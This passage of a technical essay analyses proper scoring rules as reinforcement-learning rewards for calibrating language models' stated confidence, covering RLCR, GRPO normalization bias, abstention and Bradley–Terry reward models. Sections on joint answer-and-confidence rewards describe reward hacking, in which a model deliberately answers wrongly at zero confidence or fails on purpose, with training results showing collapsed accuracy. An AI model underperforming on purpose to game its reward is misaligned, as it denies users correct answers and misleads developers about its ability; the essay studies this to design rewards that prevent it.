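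Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, prefer the weights to the convex function φ because matching weights mean matching rules, whereas different functions φ can give the same rule (adding a straight line to φ leaves the rule unchanged). Their equivalences are exact but apply to true probability distributions, not finite samples. In the terms of the first section, the theorem establishes a reduction in form and in optimum but leaves open what happens in training.

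Scoring a forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, requires one more layer of averaging. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the continuous ranked probability score, which integrates the Brier score for the event that the quantity is at most x over every x. Each cutoff x has its own full set of bets.

### Penalties for wrong answers

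Exams with negative marking use a single threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same for language models. The prompt states a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. Ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined mostly do something else. Nine grade answers simply as right or wrong, and only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know".

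The threshold reward is the earlier ticket at a different stake. Answering earns (a − t)/(1 − t), where a is now the verifier's mark, and multiplying this by 2(1 − t) gives 2(a − t). Because the stake depends on t, it affects the average over thresholds. With t uniform between 0 and 1, the unscaled threshold reward averages to q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is also a strictly proper rule, with weight 1/(2(1 − t)), but its reward for a wrong answer given with certainty is negative infinity.

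Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by rescaling before they integrate. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining 2t − 1. Compared with abstaining, answering gains 2(1 − t) or loses 2t, so answering is again a bet worth 2(a − t). The model states a confidence q, and the scorer treats it as answering at every threshold up to q. Averaging this bet over uniform thresholds gives 2qa − q². They also try weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) with both ends cut off, which gives a version of the log score bounded between −1 and 1.

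Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems in both ways. In the first, each prompt included a random threshold, and the model received the threshold reward for that value. Averaged over prompts, this contains the same decisions as the integral, but the model's refusal rate barely responded to the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. They attribute this failure to noise from sampling thresholds. In the second, the model stated a confidence and was rewarded with the integral, which avoided the problem. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, their approach raised the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 when the model could refuse, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5.

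Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found a more specific cause for trouble with a fixed penalty. Let the model answer with probability σ(v), where v is a number it learns and v₀ is its starting value. With a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t) and KL strength τ, the gradient on v is

σ′(v)·[(1 + λ)p − λ − τ(v − v₀)], where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

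If the model loses points on average by answering everything, training lowers v. Once it answers only 1% of the time, σ′(v) is about 0.01, which shrinks the reward gradient towards answering good questions and the KL penalty's gradient towards v₀ by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress while the model stops answering. This collapse happens only if different questions share the parameters that determine v. With a separate v for each prompt, the model would learn the right threshold.

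A stated confidence has no such switch. The slope of the expected Brier reward is 2(p − q), which is still 1.38 at p = 0.7 and q = 0.01. In tests on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty rule made the model stop answering, within ten training steps, questions it could still solve. Rewarding a mandatory confidence report plus correctness raised coverage, accuracy and calibration. The theory treats the confidence as a direct output, but a model that writes its confidence as text samples those words too, and their probabilities can also become extreme.

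### Correctness as the limit at threshold zero

Correctness can also be reduced to a scoring rule. At t = 0 a wrong answer carries no penalty, so the threshold reward is the plain 0/1 correctness reward. This puts all the mixture's weight on free tickets, which any forecaster with q above 0 takes, for a payoff proportional to a. A report of 0.01 therefore earns as much as one of 0.7 or 1. The rule is proper, because an honest report never does worse than another, but not strictly proper, because nearly every other report does just as well.

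It takes very little additional weight to break the tie. The reward

a + δ(2qa − q²)

has its only optimum at q = p for any δ above 0, however small. But at p = 0.7 a report of 1 costs just 0.09δ, so with δ = 0.01 a training run would have to detect a difference of 0.0009. The optimum jumps the moment δ leaves zero, while the pressure to reach it grows only in proportion to δ.

"Accuracy" can also mean correctness at the single threshold ½. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of rain and a checker counts the forecast as "rain" whenever it exceeds ½. The share of wrong verdicts is then the mixture with all its weight at ½. This too is proper but not strictly proper, since 0.51 and 0.99 yield the same verdict. Unlike the failed sampling scheme, this one uses no random draw. The verdict depends only on which side of ½ the report falls, so exaggerating 0.7 to 1 gains nothing, whereas under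 sampling it gained 0.12.

### Paying the score as a chance of a prize

A score that lies between 0 and 1, as 1 − (q − a)² does, can be turned into a literal 0/1 reward. The organizer uses the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize instead of paying it in money. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, attributes this binarized scoring rule to Hossain and Okui (2013).

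A forecaster who reports q = 0.7 wins with probability 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.7, this honest report gives the forecaster a 79% chance of winning, compared with 70% for a report of 1. One way to run the lottery is to draw two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the forecaster wins when at least one number is below q. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster wins when at least one number is above q.

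Economists use the lottery because people dislike risk. A cautious person paid in money may shade a forecast towards ½ to make the two possible payments more equal. With a single prize, that motive disappears, because a higher chance of winning is always better. This works only if, as Tsakas points out, the prize is worth the same to the forecaster whichever outcome occurs. In reinforcement learning, the policy already maximizes average reward, so the lottery would add noise with no benefit. It does show, however, that a reward of 0 or 1 can train for either accuracy or calibration.

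When the prize goes to the best scorer, forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider two forecasters who believe an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Subtracting the other forecasters' average score from each forecaster's score keeps honesty optimal, but dividing each score by the total of all scores does not, because that total can depend on the outcome.

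GRPO does both, subtracting the group's mean reward, which is harmless here, and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all the responses in a group give the same answer, with confidences spread closely around q. Under the Brier reward, a small increase in confidence gains 2(1 − q) per unit if the answer is right and loses 2q if it is wrong. Averaged over many such questions with success rate p, these slopes cancel at q = p. But the standard deviation within each group is proportional to the size of the slope, so dividing by it makes the upward push from a right answer equal in size to the downward push from a wrong one. The average push is proportional to 2p − 1, which drives the confidence towards 1 whenever p is above ½, just as the linear score does.

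Actual training need not go this far, because groups that mix right and wrong answers behave differently. Che and colleagues found a similar effect with threshold rewards. When a group of eight contains one attempted answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is 2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make the model answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but in such groups the threshold is 50%.

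### Subtracting the stated probability

Maio's reward for a sampled option is c − p, where p is the policy's own probability for that option and c is 1 if the option is right. This is half the payoff of the ticket priced exactly at the forecaster's own probability. That payoff is 2(a − q), the slope of 2qa − q² with respect to q. The reward therefore measures whether buying one more ticket would have paid, and on average an honest forecaster breaks even on that ticket.

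This also explains why the update follows the Brier score only if it holds p fixed inside the reward, as the first section showed. Otherwise, the update would maximize the profit on that one ticket.

Suppose there are two options, the first is right 70% of the time, and the policy gives it probability s. Under the 0/1 reward, the average slope of the objective in s is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at every s, so training pushes the policy to s = 1. Subtracting the policy's probability from the reward changes the slope to 2(0.7 − s), which is 0.4 at s = 0.5, 0 at s = 0.7, and negative above that.

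Sampling several answers is another way to obtain a Brier reward. From M samples, *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) estimates the reward as twice the share that are correct, minus the share of pairs that agree. If three of four samples are the correct answer, "Ramaphosa", and one is "Zuma", the estimate is 2 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 1. In the two-option case, the estimate averages 0.58 for a policy with s = 0.7 and 0.40 for one with s = 1. Rewarding a single sampled answer for correctness favors certainty, and subtracting the agreement between samples supplies the missing quadratic term. The method requires only the correct option and a way to tell whether two answers match.

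The Brier score can sharply reduce accuracy when used as a reward for a sampled option. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) reports one run that used this reward, treating the score as a fixed number in each update. Accuracy on rating questions fell from 63.6% to 11.1% for SST-5, which contains film reviews with five sentiment levels, and from 50.5% to 4.4% for Yelp reviews. Both results are far below the 20% that random guessing would give.

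The likely reason is that the squared error is small for a wrong option to which the policy gives a low probability. Suppose the right option has probability 0.4 and four wrong ones have 0.15 each. If the reward is minus the sampled option's squared error, sampling the right option gives −0.36 and sampling a wrong one gives −0.02, so the update moves probability towards the wrong ones. The problem disappears if the policy samples the forecast itself. For example, if a language model writes "0.7", the Brier rule can score that number directly. Antunes and colleagues describe a variant in Laya, an open decision model. This variant adds random noise to the model's scores for the options, then rewards the resulting distribution with a proper scoring rule.

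Both c and c − p avoided the collapse. Accuracy on SST-5 was about 62% with either reward and with direct differentiation of the Brier score, so it does not distinguish these methods, even though the plain reward has no term to keep the probabilities calibrated. The evidence on calibration is less favourable to sampling. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, *StartLux-Decision* (2026) compared ordinary cross-entropy training with direct optimization of a log score plus some additional terms. The direct method reduced calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points. Policy gradients from sampled answers reached a similar decision-quality score but did not improve calibration.

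### What the weights add

A verifier provides a, which records whether the answer was right, but not w(t), the weight on each threshold. The rules so far differ only in those weights. The table gives the penalty relative to someone who knew the outcome, where "right" means a = 1.

| Weight at threshold t | Resulting rule | q = 0.7, right | q = 0.7, wrong | q = 0.99, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | Correctness reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
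| All at ½ | Wrong verdicts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 everywhere | Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 1/(2(1 − t)) | Averaged threshold reward | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.62 |
| 1/(2t(1 − t)) | Log score | 0.36 | 1.20 | 4.61 |

The first row is all zeros because the correctness reward depends only on the answer and does not penalize the report.

A user's threshold t reflects how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed event, in the ratio t to 1 − t. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) gives the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The city's decision depends only on whether the forecast is above 60%. The Brier score weights all such users equally, while the log score gives most of its weight to those who act at probabilities near 0 or 1.

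A perfect forecaster would rank first under all of these rules. The ranking of imperfect forecasters can depend on the rule, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that even unlimited data would not settle it. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with forecasts of solar flares one day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better average Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But Dublin's log score was 0.587, while the Korean agency's was infinite, which happens when even one outcome that occurs was given zero probability. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score for this reason, calling it an unacceptable value judgment to treat such a mistake as unforgivable.

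One answer is to compare forecasters at every threshold before choosing any weights. A Murphy diagram plots the average loss from a forecaster's mistakes at each threshold t. Its height at ½ is the rate of wrong verdicts, and the area under it is the average Brier score. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper rule. The curve for the US weather agency NOAA was below the curve for the Korean forecasts at every threshold, so NOAA did better whatever the weights.

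When the curves cross, someone has to choose how to weight the thresholds. Flores and colleagues argue that in medicine the weights should cover the range of costs and disease rates that clinicians expect to face. A model could be poorly calibrated outside that range without affecting any decision. For language models, the choice of weights matters whenever a model is too small or trained too briefly to be right at every threshold. Training under the Brier score and under the log score would then lead to different compromises, and the answer key provides no basis for choosing between them.

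### Calibration and resolution

A proper scoring rule also rewards more than calibration. Group a model's answers by stated confidence q, and let r(q) be the share that are right in each group and m the share that are right overall. The average Brier score splits into three parts:

average of (q − r(q))² − average of (r(q) − m)² + m(1 − m).

The first is calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The second is resolution, which measures how well confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. The third is the uncertainty in the outcomes, which no change in confidence can reduce.

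The model from the first section gets 60% of its questions right and always states 0.6, so it has no calibration error but also no resolution, and its Brier score is 0.24. Suppose it can divide the questions into two equal groups, and is right 90% of the time in one and 30% in the other. If it states 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, its resolution is 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.15. If it states 0.99 and 0.5, it is overconfident in both groups, with a calibration error of 0.024, but its Brier score of 0.174 is still better than the 0.24 it gets with perfect calibration by always stating 0.6.

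Measurements of these parts can change considerably with the choice of bins for grouping nearby confidences. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by fitting the best non-decreasing correction to the stated probabilities. The calibration error is how much this correction improves the score, and the resolution is how much better the corrected forecast scores than a constant one. This works for any proper rule, including the log score.

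Training on proper scores can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model that runs the same layers up to eight times before answering, using the sum of the Brier and log scores after every pass as the loss. Between the third pass and the eighth, accuracy on the test questions rose from 70.4% to 72.0%. But the model's confidence kept rising after most of its answers had stopped changing, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.082 to 0.093. SmolLM2-1.7B, which makes a single pass and was trained on the same data with the same loss, was right only 58.4% of the time but had a lower calibration error of 0.069, which varied by 0.020 between runs.

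The uncertainty term is fixed only if the answers are fixed. A model that chooses its answers as well as its confidence in them can shrink the term by answering correctly more often, or by giving answers that are reliably wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

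## Rewarding an answer and its stated confidence together

A language model that forecasts whether its own answer is right can change the outcome it is forecasting, unlike a weather forecaster, because it also writes the answer. Suppose its best guess at the South African president has a 0.7 chance of being right. If it gives that answer and states a confidence of 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it answers "Napoleon" and states 0, its Brier score is 0, which is perfect. A policy that gave a wrong answer and stated 0 on every prompt would be perfectly calibrated.

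The tickets from the previous section explain the loophole. At a stated confidence of q, they earn 2qc − q² in total, where c is the verifier's mark, and the Brier score is c minus these earnings. A forecaster's report doesn't affect whether it rains, so rewarding the earnings and penalizing the Brier score create the same incentives. The incentives differ when the model also chooses the answer, because its choice can change c, and the Brier penalty leaves out the reward of c for being right.

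*Beyond Binary Rewards* puts that reward back:

c − (q − c)² = 2qc − q²

The paper's name for training on this sum is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has probability p of being right, stating confidence p is still best and earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and states its probability honestly. In the example, this earns 0.49 on average, while "Napoleon" at confidence 0 earns nothing. The plain correctness reward favors the same answer, and the only evidence RLCR needs is the verifier's mark.

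The incentive to improve is stronger when p is already high, though. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the best expected reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. The correctness reward would add 0.1 in both cases. At a stated confidence of 0, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so a model that always states 0 on some type of question has no incentive to answer it better.

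### How large the correctness reward must be

The theorem behind RLCR covers rewards of the form λc − S(q, c), where S is a scoring rule written as a penalty and λ is the reward for a correct answer. Honest confidence is optimal whenever S is proper, because λc doesn't depend on q. Whether the model should also try to be right depends on how the best expected reward changes with p:

V(p) = λp − p·S(p, 1) − (1 − p)·S(p, 0)

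A change in p affects V directly and also through the report, but the second effect is zero because the report is already the best one. This leaves

V′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The bracket is the extra penalty for turning out right instead of wrong at confidence p. It is positive at low confidence, because a right answer then makes the forecast a bad one, and λ must be at least as large as the bracket to offset it. For the Brier score the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough. Under the log score with λ = 1, a model that has a 20% chance of being right and states 0.2 earns −0.30 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The guarantee therefore holds only for a particular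 class of proper scoring rules, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, turned this into an easier test. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, the model can't gain by misreporting or by failing on purpose exactly when

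f′(q) = (1 − q)·v(q) and g′(q) = −q·v(q) for some v(q) ≥ 0, and f(0) ≥ g(0),

where f(0) and g(0) are the limits as q approaches 0. The conditions on the slopes are the mixture theorem again, with v equal to twice the weight on each threshold. Only the comparison at zero confidence is new. Since f never falls and g never rises as q grows, the gap between them is smallest at q = 0, and a right answer that pays at least as much as a wrong one there does so everywhere. If v is positive throughout, honesty and full effort are the only optimum.

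The Brier score alone fails the test, because a right answer at confidence 0 gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. RLCR just passes, because both get 0. A reward with an unbounded penalty can also pass. The uniform average of the threshold rewards gives q for a right answer at confidence q and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty for confident errors has no limit, but both rewards are 0 at q = 0, so it passes. The log score fails because its penalty for right answers at low confidence is unbounded.

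Every weighted average of threshold rewards passes for the same reason: a model that states a confidence of 0 declines all the bets and gets 0 whether it was right or wrong. Tan and colleagues also prove that any reward that passes is such an average, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. Averaging correctness over thresholds therefore still works when the model forecasts whether its own answers are correct, provided the reward is what the bets earn, not how far they fall short of what perfect knowledge would earn.

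A model can exploit a reward that fails the test by lowering its own success rate. Suppose the best expected reward is higher for a 20% chance of success than for a 60% chance. A model with a 60% chance could then gain by answering properly a third of the time, writing gibberish otherwise, and stating 0.2. Because the best expected reward V is convex in the chance of success, failing every time and stating 0 would earn at least as much. For example, doubling the Brier term gives the reward c − 2(q − c)², whose best expected value is 2p² − p. This is negative for p below ½, while failing on purpose and stating 0 earns 0, so the model does best by trying only on questions it would probably get right and failing the rest on purpose. With a full log score added to correctness, the threshold is about 0.65.

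### Selective failure in training

To test whether a model learns to exploit these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, under a range of rewards. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are collections of maths problems. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the modified version removes two of the paragraphs at random, so the model sometimes lacks the evidence it needs. The table gives accuracy after training and the chance of success below which, in theory, the model would get more reward by failing on purpose.

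| Reward | Failing pays below | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score only | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 0.65 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0.5 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
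| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | never | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Averaged threshold reward | never | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

With only a calibration reward, the model almost stopped giving correct answers. Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions by about a sixth on the easy ones and by more than half on the hard ones. By the end of training under these rewards, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might well prefer that reply to a guess when the evidence is missing, but it is harder to defend on the easy questions. A developer who looked only at calibration would not notice the drop in accuracy.

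The break-even point predicts the results poorly. On the hard BigMath problems the model succeeded about a third of the time, well below ½, yet doubling the Brier term barely lowered its accuracy. This may be partly because the average hides many problems that the model nearly always solves. On DeepMath the same reward wiped out accuracy at every difficulty level. The theory shows where a model gets more reward by failing, but not whether it will learn to do so in a particular training run. A reward that passes the test can still lower accuracy. With the averaged threshold reward, the model solved 29% of the hard DeepMath problems, against 42% with a reward for correctness alone, and the theory doesn't explain the difference.

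Giving a log score a small weight removes nearly all of the incentive to fail on purpose. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, deliberate failure raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is around 1% or less. On all four datasets, accuracy under this reward stayed close to accuracy under a reward for correctness alone. Limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 would remove the remaining incentive.

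### RLCR's results

The experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer and another third lacked both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

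The researchers trained the comparison model on correctness alone and asked for its confidence after it had answered. A stronger baseline added a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The last two columns are averages over six datasets not used in training, on subjects such as trivia and maths.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
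|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain has a calibration error of 0.37, so the correctness-trained model must have stated a confidence close to 1 on nearly every question. RLCR removed almost all of that error while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09, whereas adding an analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

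RLCR was still the best of the methods on unfamiliar datasets, but its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 21 points, which is a large gap. The model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When it answered the same question several times, its confidences in the different answers should have added up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other datasets.

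The maths results were weaker. RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the classifier scored the right one higher 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. A short round of supervised training on uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, raised RLCR's figure to 78% and lowered its calibration error to 0.08. But it also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. The researchers suspect that the supervised training made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

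Other methods avoid the conflict between the two goals instead of balancing them. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives separate credit to the answer and the confidence statement, and it matched RLCR on accuracy and calibration error across three models. If the calibration score never affects the answer's tokens, it can't encourage wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues got a similar separation from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict the policy's reward. With a correctness reward, the critic's squared-error loss is a Brier score on its prediction of success. The critic's output served as a strong baseline for confidence, and the critic doesn't generate answers that this loss could make worse.

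### Following a threshold in the prompt

The threshold reward averages to a strictly proper score. But when Wu, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with a random threshold t in each prompt, the model's behavior barely changed with t. It was overconfident even at t near 1, where it should answer only if certain.

He and colleagues reproduced the failure in October 2026. During training, the abstention rates for thresholds t of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were nearly the same. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty whenever a group has only two different rewards. The threshold can therefore influence the update through the penalty only in groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare from the start and became rarer. Eventually most groups had a single reward value and produced no update.

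Leaving out the division restores the signal but exposes a second problem, the unbounded penalty of t/(1 − t). A wrong answer costs 0.11 at t = 0.1 and 9 at t = 0.9, so a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate the update. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b:

right: (1 − t)^b  wrong: −t(1 − t)^(b−1)  abstain: 0

The expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b−1)·(p − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t, whatever the value of b. With b = 0, this is the original reward. With b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which is half of the previous section's ticket. During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1.

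With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base did respond clearly to the threshold. Averaged over eight benchmarks, its abstention rate rose from about 19% at t = 0.1 to about 49% at t = 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% specified in the prompt. On two sets of competition problems, the model responded to threshold differences as small as 0.01, and abstention kept rising up to t = 0.95, beyond the maximum of 0.90 used in training.

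The ablations are the best evidence for the diagnosis. Putting the standard deviation back made the abstention rates overlap again. Keeping b = 0 throughout separated the rates early, but they fluctuated sharply. Keeping b = 1 throughout stopped them from separating, even though that reward has bounded penalties and the same optimum. He and colleagues think the penalty for errors is then too weak early in training for the model to learn when to abstain. An ideal learner would make the same decisions under all these rewards, so the differences come entirely from the optimization. On the final benchmarks, the choice of b affected overall scores less than it affected the training curves.

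The same study compares threshold training with RLCR, whose answers an outside program can discard when the stated confidence is below a threshold t. The study scores a right answer as 1 − t, a wrong one as −t and an abstention as 0, then averages over ten thresholds. Integrating this score over all thresholds and doubling the result gives exactly RLCR's reward, but RLCR scored higher than threshold training only with the smaller of two models. The scores were 0.235 for RLCR and 0.214 for threshold training with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.236 and 0.261 with a 30-billion-parameter model. The RLCR model stated confidences to only one decimal place, such as 0.7 or 0.8, so an outside threshold could not separate answers more finely than that.

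### Forecasting outcomes the model doesn't control

A maths answer is right or wrong once written, so a confidence of 0.7 reflects the limits of the model's knowledge. A model forecasting an experiment or an election can't affect the outcome, so it can't err deliberately, and a proper scoring rule needs no correctness reward. Any remaining failure must come from the training method or the data.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this with the log score. In their first experiment, a toy model picked a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. Standard GRPO drove the forecast to 0.99 in every category with a rate above ½ and to 0.01 in every category with a rate below ½. The calibration error was 0.239, and it fell to 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

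In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a particular gene would strongly change the activity of a set of other genes, and the reward was based on laboratory results.

| Training method | Calibration error | Accuracy at a ½ cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 68% |

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each response with the average reward of the others in its group and, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. In effect, standard GRPO rewarded picking the likelier outcome, even though the underlying score was strictly proper. Accuracy barely differs between the methods because exaggerating a forecast from 0.7 to 0.99 leaves it on the same side of 0.5.

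The cause is the Brier score bias derived in the previous section. This bias grows as the forecasts become more extreme. Bereket and Leskovec ruled out GRPO's clipping of large updates as the cause, since changing it made no difference in the toy experiment. RLCR's developers also got their good results with a modified GRPO that leaves out the standard deviation, following Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

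Even with that correction, training on different proper scores produces different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election, using only articles from before a cutoff date. They changed only the score between training runs. On 965 new questions, the model trained on the log score had a lower calibration error than the one trained on the Brier score, 0.043 against 0.057. The Brier-trained model had a marginally better Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653. Before training, the calibration error was 0.110 and the Brier score was 0.186.

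A score that puts most of its weight on thresholds near ½ did worst, with a calibration error of 0.095. Only 28.5% of the test events happened and the trained models mostly gave low probabilities, so this score probably gave them little guidance at those probabilities. However, the main comparison used one run per score, and some runs produced about seven times as much text as others, so not every difference is due to the shape of the score.

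Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model with the Brier score against the final result failed. They attribute the failure to the noise in a single result and to updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning. They then replaced the result with the share of past games won from similar positions, and stopped the updates from changing the reasoning. In one version they did this by having the model predict without writing any reasoning, and that version was as well calibrated as the betting market.

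Replacing the result with the true win rate removes noise from the reward without changing the best forecast. Noise can't fully explain the failure, since Bereket and Leskovec obtained calibrated forecasts from single outcomes, as did Turtel and colleagues to a lesser degree. In the football case, damage to the reasoning or other differences between the set-ups may have mattered more. Using the win rate also requires more evidence than using a single result. Football has thousands of earlier games in similar positions, but a question about one particular election has no comparable record.

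## What a Bradley–Terry probability forecasts

A reward model also forecasts which of two responses a rater will choose, an event it doesn't control. Unlike an election, this event can be repeated, because developers can show the same pair to more raters and count their choices. Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model by grading this forecast with the log score, which is strictly proper.

### The event and its score

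Suppose a share p of raters prefer the Ramaphosa response to the Zuma one, and the reward model predicts q = σ(r_A − r_B). Averaged over raters, the log penalty is

−p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the whole fitting objective in this form, with one such term for every pair of responses. If p is 0.80, the best score gap is ln 4, or 1.39, and the average penalty is 0.50. A gap of 3 would mean a forecast of 0.95 and an average penalty of 0.65.

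The forecast equals the raters' actual preference frequency on every pair only if a single set of scores fits all the pairs and the reward model has enough data to find it. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward varies smoothly with a response's embedding (the list of numbers that represents its text) and training gets close to the lowest possible loss. However, the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. The main factor in their error bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of dimensions in the embedding and k a measure of smoothness. With k = 4 and d = 4,096, a thousand times as much data would shrink it by less than 1%, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method works with realistic amounts of data.

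A Bradley–Terry probability forecasts how likely a rater drawn at random from a given pool, working under given instructions, is to choose the first response to a prompt over the second. A different pool or different instructions could change the true probability even if the responses stay the same. A forecast of 0.80 isn't the probability that the response is correct, nor does it measure how much better raters find it. It also doesn't distinguish between 80% of raters always choosing the response and each rater choosing it 80% of the time. Sun and colleagues derive the model by assuming that raters differ from one another but each makes fixed choices, and they note that random variation within each choice can lead to the same formula.

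What the model forecasts also depends on how developers record the votes. Preference datasets often collapse several raters' votes into one majority label, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. A model fitted to such labels forecasts a panel's majority vote. If 80% of raters prefer a response, a panel of three will favour it about 90% of the time, so a model calibrated to the panel's labels should predict about 0.90.

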